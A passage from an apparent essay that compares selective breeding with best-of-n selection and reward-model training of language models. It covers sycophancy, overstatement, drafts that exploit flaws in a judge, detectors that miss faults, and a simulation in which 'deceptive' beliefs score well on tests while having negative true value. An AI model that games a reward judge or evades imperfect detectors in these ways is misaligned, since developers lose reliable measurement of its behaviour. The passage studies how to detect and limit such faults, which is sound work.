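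Drawing fewer drafts requires no detector, but it is a poor choice if the trait can be measured. Convincingness and overstatement both shift in proportion to the selection intensity, so cutting n from 16 to 4 reduces the gain in convincingness and the rise in overstatement by the same proportion. A smaller n is more useful when the trait is concentrated at the very top of the ranking, or when a reward model gives a few rare outputs badly wrong scores. However, on prompts where the reward model scores correction higher, a smaller n removes less sycophancy.

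Picking at random from the top four of 16 drafts raises convincingness by 1.20 standard deviations, compared with 1.03 for picking the best of four, but it requires generating four times as many drafts. Under either rule, no output can become more than four times as likely as it was before selection. If one draft in a thousand exploits a flaw in the judge and always gets the top score, the editor prints such a draft 0.4% of the time under both rules, compared with 1.6% when picking the best of 16.

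To control length, a developer can compare only drafts of similar length, for example by sorting them into bands and keeping the best quarter of each. The average length of the training data could then change only through selection within the bands. The same method works for formatting if bulleted replies are compared only with other bulleted replies. Maize breeders have used this idea to deal with uneven soil. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* describes how Gardner in 1961 divided a field into blocks and picked the best plants within each, so that plants were not chosen just for growing in fertile soil. Selecting individual plants for yield had previously achieved very little, but with this method yields rose by about 4% a year.

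The maize result shows that choosing within blocks can make selection more accurate, but it isn't evidence that length bands would improve a language model. Controlling length also doesn't limit other unwanted traits, and it did not prevent overoptimization in the trials described earlier.

Shapira and colleagues expect sycophancy when people judge replies to their own prompts. Using separate labellers might reduce it, though this is untested. A separate labeller might share a user's misconception only as often as the general public does. If one person in five holds the misconception, separate labelling would remove about four fifths of the bias that comes from labellers preferring their own beliefs. It would help less with widespread misconceptions and would not address labellers' preference for replies that sound supportive. It might also make labels less accurate in other ways, since the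 person who wrote a request knows best what it meant.

Shapira and colleagues also think their results support replacing some human judgement with explicit rules or oversight by other models. This avoids copying the labellers' tastes, but the rules can have similar faults, as Meta's rubric for social harmony did.

### Control lines and records

Better feed can make a selected flock heavier even if selection has had no effect. Breeders allow for this with a *control line*, a group from the same stock that they keep in the same conditions but breed without selection.

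*Selective breeding and selection mapping using a novel wild-derived heterogeneous stock* describes an experiment in which researchers bred some groups of mice for tameness and kept a control group alongside them until the twelfth generation. They defined the response as the selected group's mean minus the control group's mean, so any change that affected both groups cancelled out. They estimated heritability by fitting a line to the response against the cumulative selection differential.

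For a model, the control line is a copy trained on randomly picked outputs. If curation runs for several rounds, this copy needs as many rounds and as much data as the copy trained on the chosen outputs. With a reward model, the closest equivalent is one trained on labels assigned by coin toss. That reward model would still score some outputs higher by chance, so the developer would need several such runs.

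All of this requires information that most people discard when they choose an output. A useful record of any curation step would contain five things:

| What to record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The number of candidates (n), with the model, prompts and sampling settings | Calculating how strong the selection was |
| The criterion in writing, and who applied it | Repeating the choice with other judges |
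| The rejected outputs | Measuring the selection differential of any trait, including one that someone thinks of later |
| One random pick from each batch | Comparing the chosen outputs with unselected ones, and training a control model |
| A list of traits, with measurements before and after | Separating changes that someone set out to test from those found by searching |

The rejected outputs are the most valuable part of the record, because nobody can list every trait in advance. OpenAI could not have traced the goblins to a reward signal if it had kept only the selected outputs. Storing all the drafts takes little space, about 40 megabytes for 1,000 batches of sixteen 400-word drafts. Methods that find traits automatically, such as the sparse autoencoders that Movva and colleagues applied to preference data, also need the rejected outputs.

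The number of batches also matters. From 400 batches, the editor would estimate the rise in unsupported claims at 12 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.6 points, which is clear enough to act on. From 20 batches, the standard error would be about 11 points. The developer should list the traits to test before anyone looks at the results. If a developer tests 20 traits that have not changed, on average one will pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

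Soubki and colleagues advise developers to track unwanted traits throughout training. In their experiment with the network's internal features, most of the change happened in the first five of 20 steps. A developer who notices such a shift early can stop the run before using the rest of the budget.

### Faults that the detector misses

A penalty can only target traits that somebody measures, and the detector it relies on makes mistakes. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimizing against an imperfect measure of agreement may exploit its errors. A reply can endorse a user's view by what it leaves out, and a detector may classify such a reply as neutral.

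Suppose half the variance in an overstatement detector's readings is random error, and the developer sets the penalty so that the chosen drafts have the same average reading as all the drafts. The chosen drafts' true tendency to overstate still rises by 0.27 standard deviations, about half as much as with no penalty, and 15% of articles contain an unsupported claim. The average reading stays the same because the detector underrates the chosen drafts by the same amount. A developer who knows how unreliable the detector is can prevent the rise by doubling the penalty, and convincingness then increases by 1.61 standard deviations instead of 1.69.

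A fault that the detector misses is harder to correct for, and penalizing the faults it does detect may even increase the one it misses. Suppose the detector flags unsourced claims but not invented sources. Each fault has a correlation of 0.3 with convincingness, and the two have a correlation of −0.5 with each other, because a draft that uses one to make its case has less need for the other. With no penalty, the tendency to invent sources rises by 0.53 standard deviations. It rises by 0.83 when the editor uses a restricted index to keep the level of unsourced claims constant.

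Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, explored the same problem in populations of simulated models. Each simulated model is a set of beliefs, not a language model. Each belief has a test score and a true value, which is its actual effect on the world. Models with higher average test scores leave more copies in the next generation. A belief counts as deceptive if its test score is positive but its true value is negative.

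In the simplest version, the outcome depended mainly on the correlation between test scores and true values. With no correlation, the share of beliefs that were deceptive rose from about 25% to 35%. With a perfect correlation, none were. The models' final test scores were almost the same in every case, at 0.39 to 0.43, so a developer who saw only the scores could not have known how well they correlated with true values.

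Eicher then tried to improve the process in a more complex version and compared each change with an unmodified baseline:

| Change | Test score | True value | Share of deceptive beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs | No clear change | −0.060 | Not reported in the text |
| Scores that track true value increasingly well | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) | −4.4 points |
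| Both, with random changes to beliefs | No clear change | +0.122 | −8.7 points |

On their own, the new questions made things worse. Eicher suggests that they temporarily disrupted the population, but the scoring rule is a simpler explanation. By definition, a deceptive belief scores positively on any question that tests it, so adding questions about deceptive beliefs can reward the models that hold them. Adding tests for a known fault helps only if the tests distinguish the fault from good behaviour.

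Eicher concludes that only the combination of changes reduced deception without lowering test scores. The combination left scores at the baseline, but this was lower than with random changes to beliefs alone (which Eicher calls mutation), which raised scores by 0.150. Eicher also did not test the changes in pairs, so the simulation does not show whether all of them are necessary.

The best protection against an imperfect detector is a *held-out measure*, one not used for choosing or training. It works best if its errors differ from the detector's. For example, if a program screens drafts for unsupported claims, a person could check a random sample against the sources. Gao and colleagues similarly used a large reward model in their overoptimization experiments. To notice a rise in unsupported claims from 10% to 15%, a checker would need to read about 400 drafts from before the change and 400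 from after.

A held-out measure stays independent only if nobody uses it for selection. If a developer trains 20 models and releases the one with the best result on the held-out measure, that measure has become another selection criterion. On average, the result will make the chosen model look better than it is, so the developer needs to check a fresh sample of its outputs after making the choice.

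Weaker selection limits every trait at once, including those nobody has thought of, which penalties and held-out measures don't help with. If 1% of a model's outputs have some unnoticed fault, best-of-4 can raise that share to at most 4%, whereas best-of-16 could raise it to 15%. These limits apply to a single round. Ten rounds of best-of-4 can be as strong as one choice among a million drafts, so a developer who relies on weak selection also has to count the rounds.
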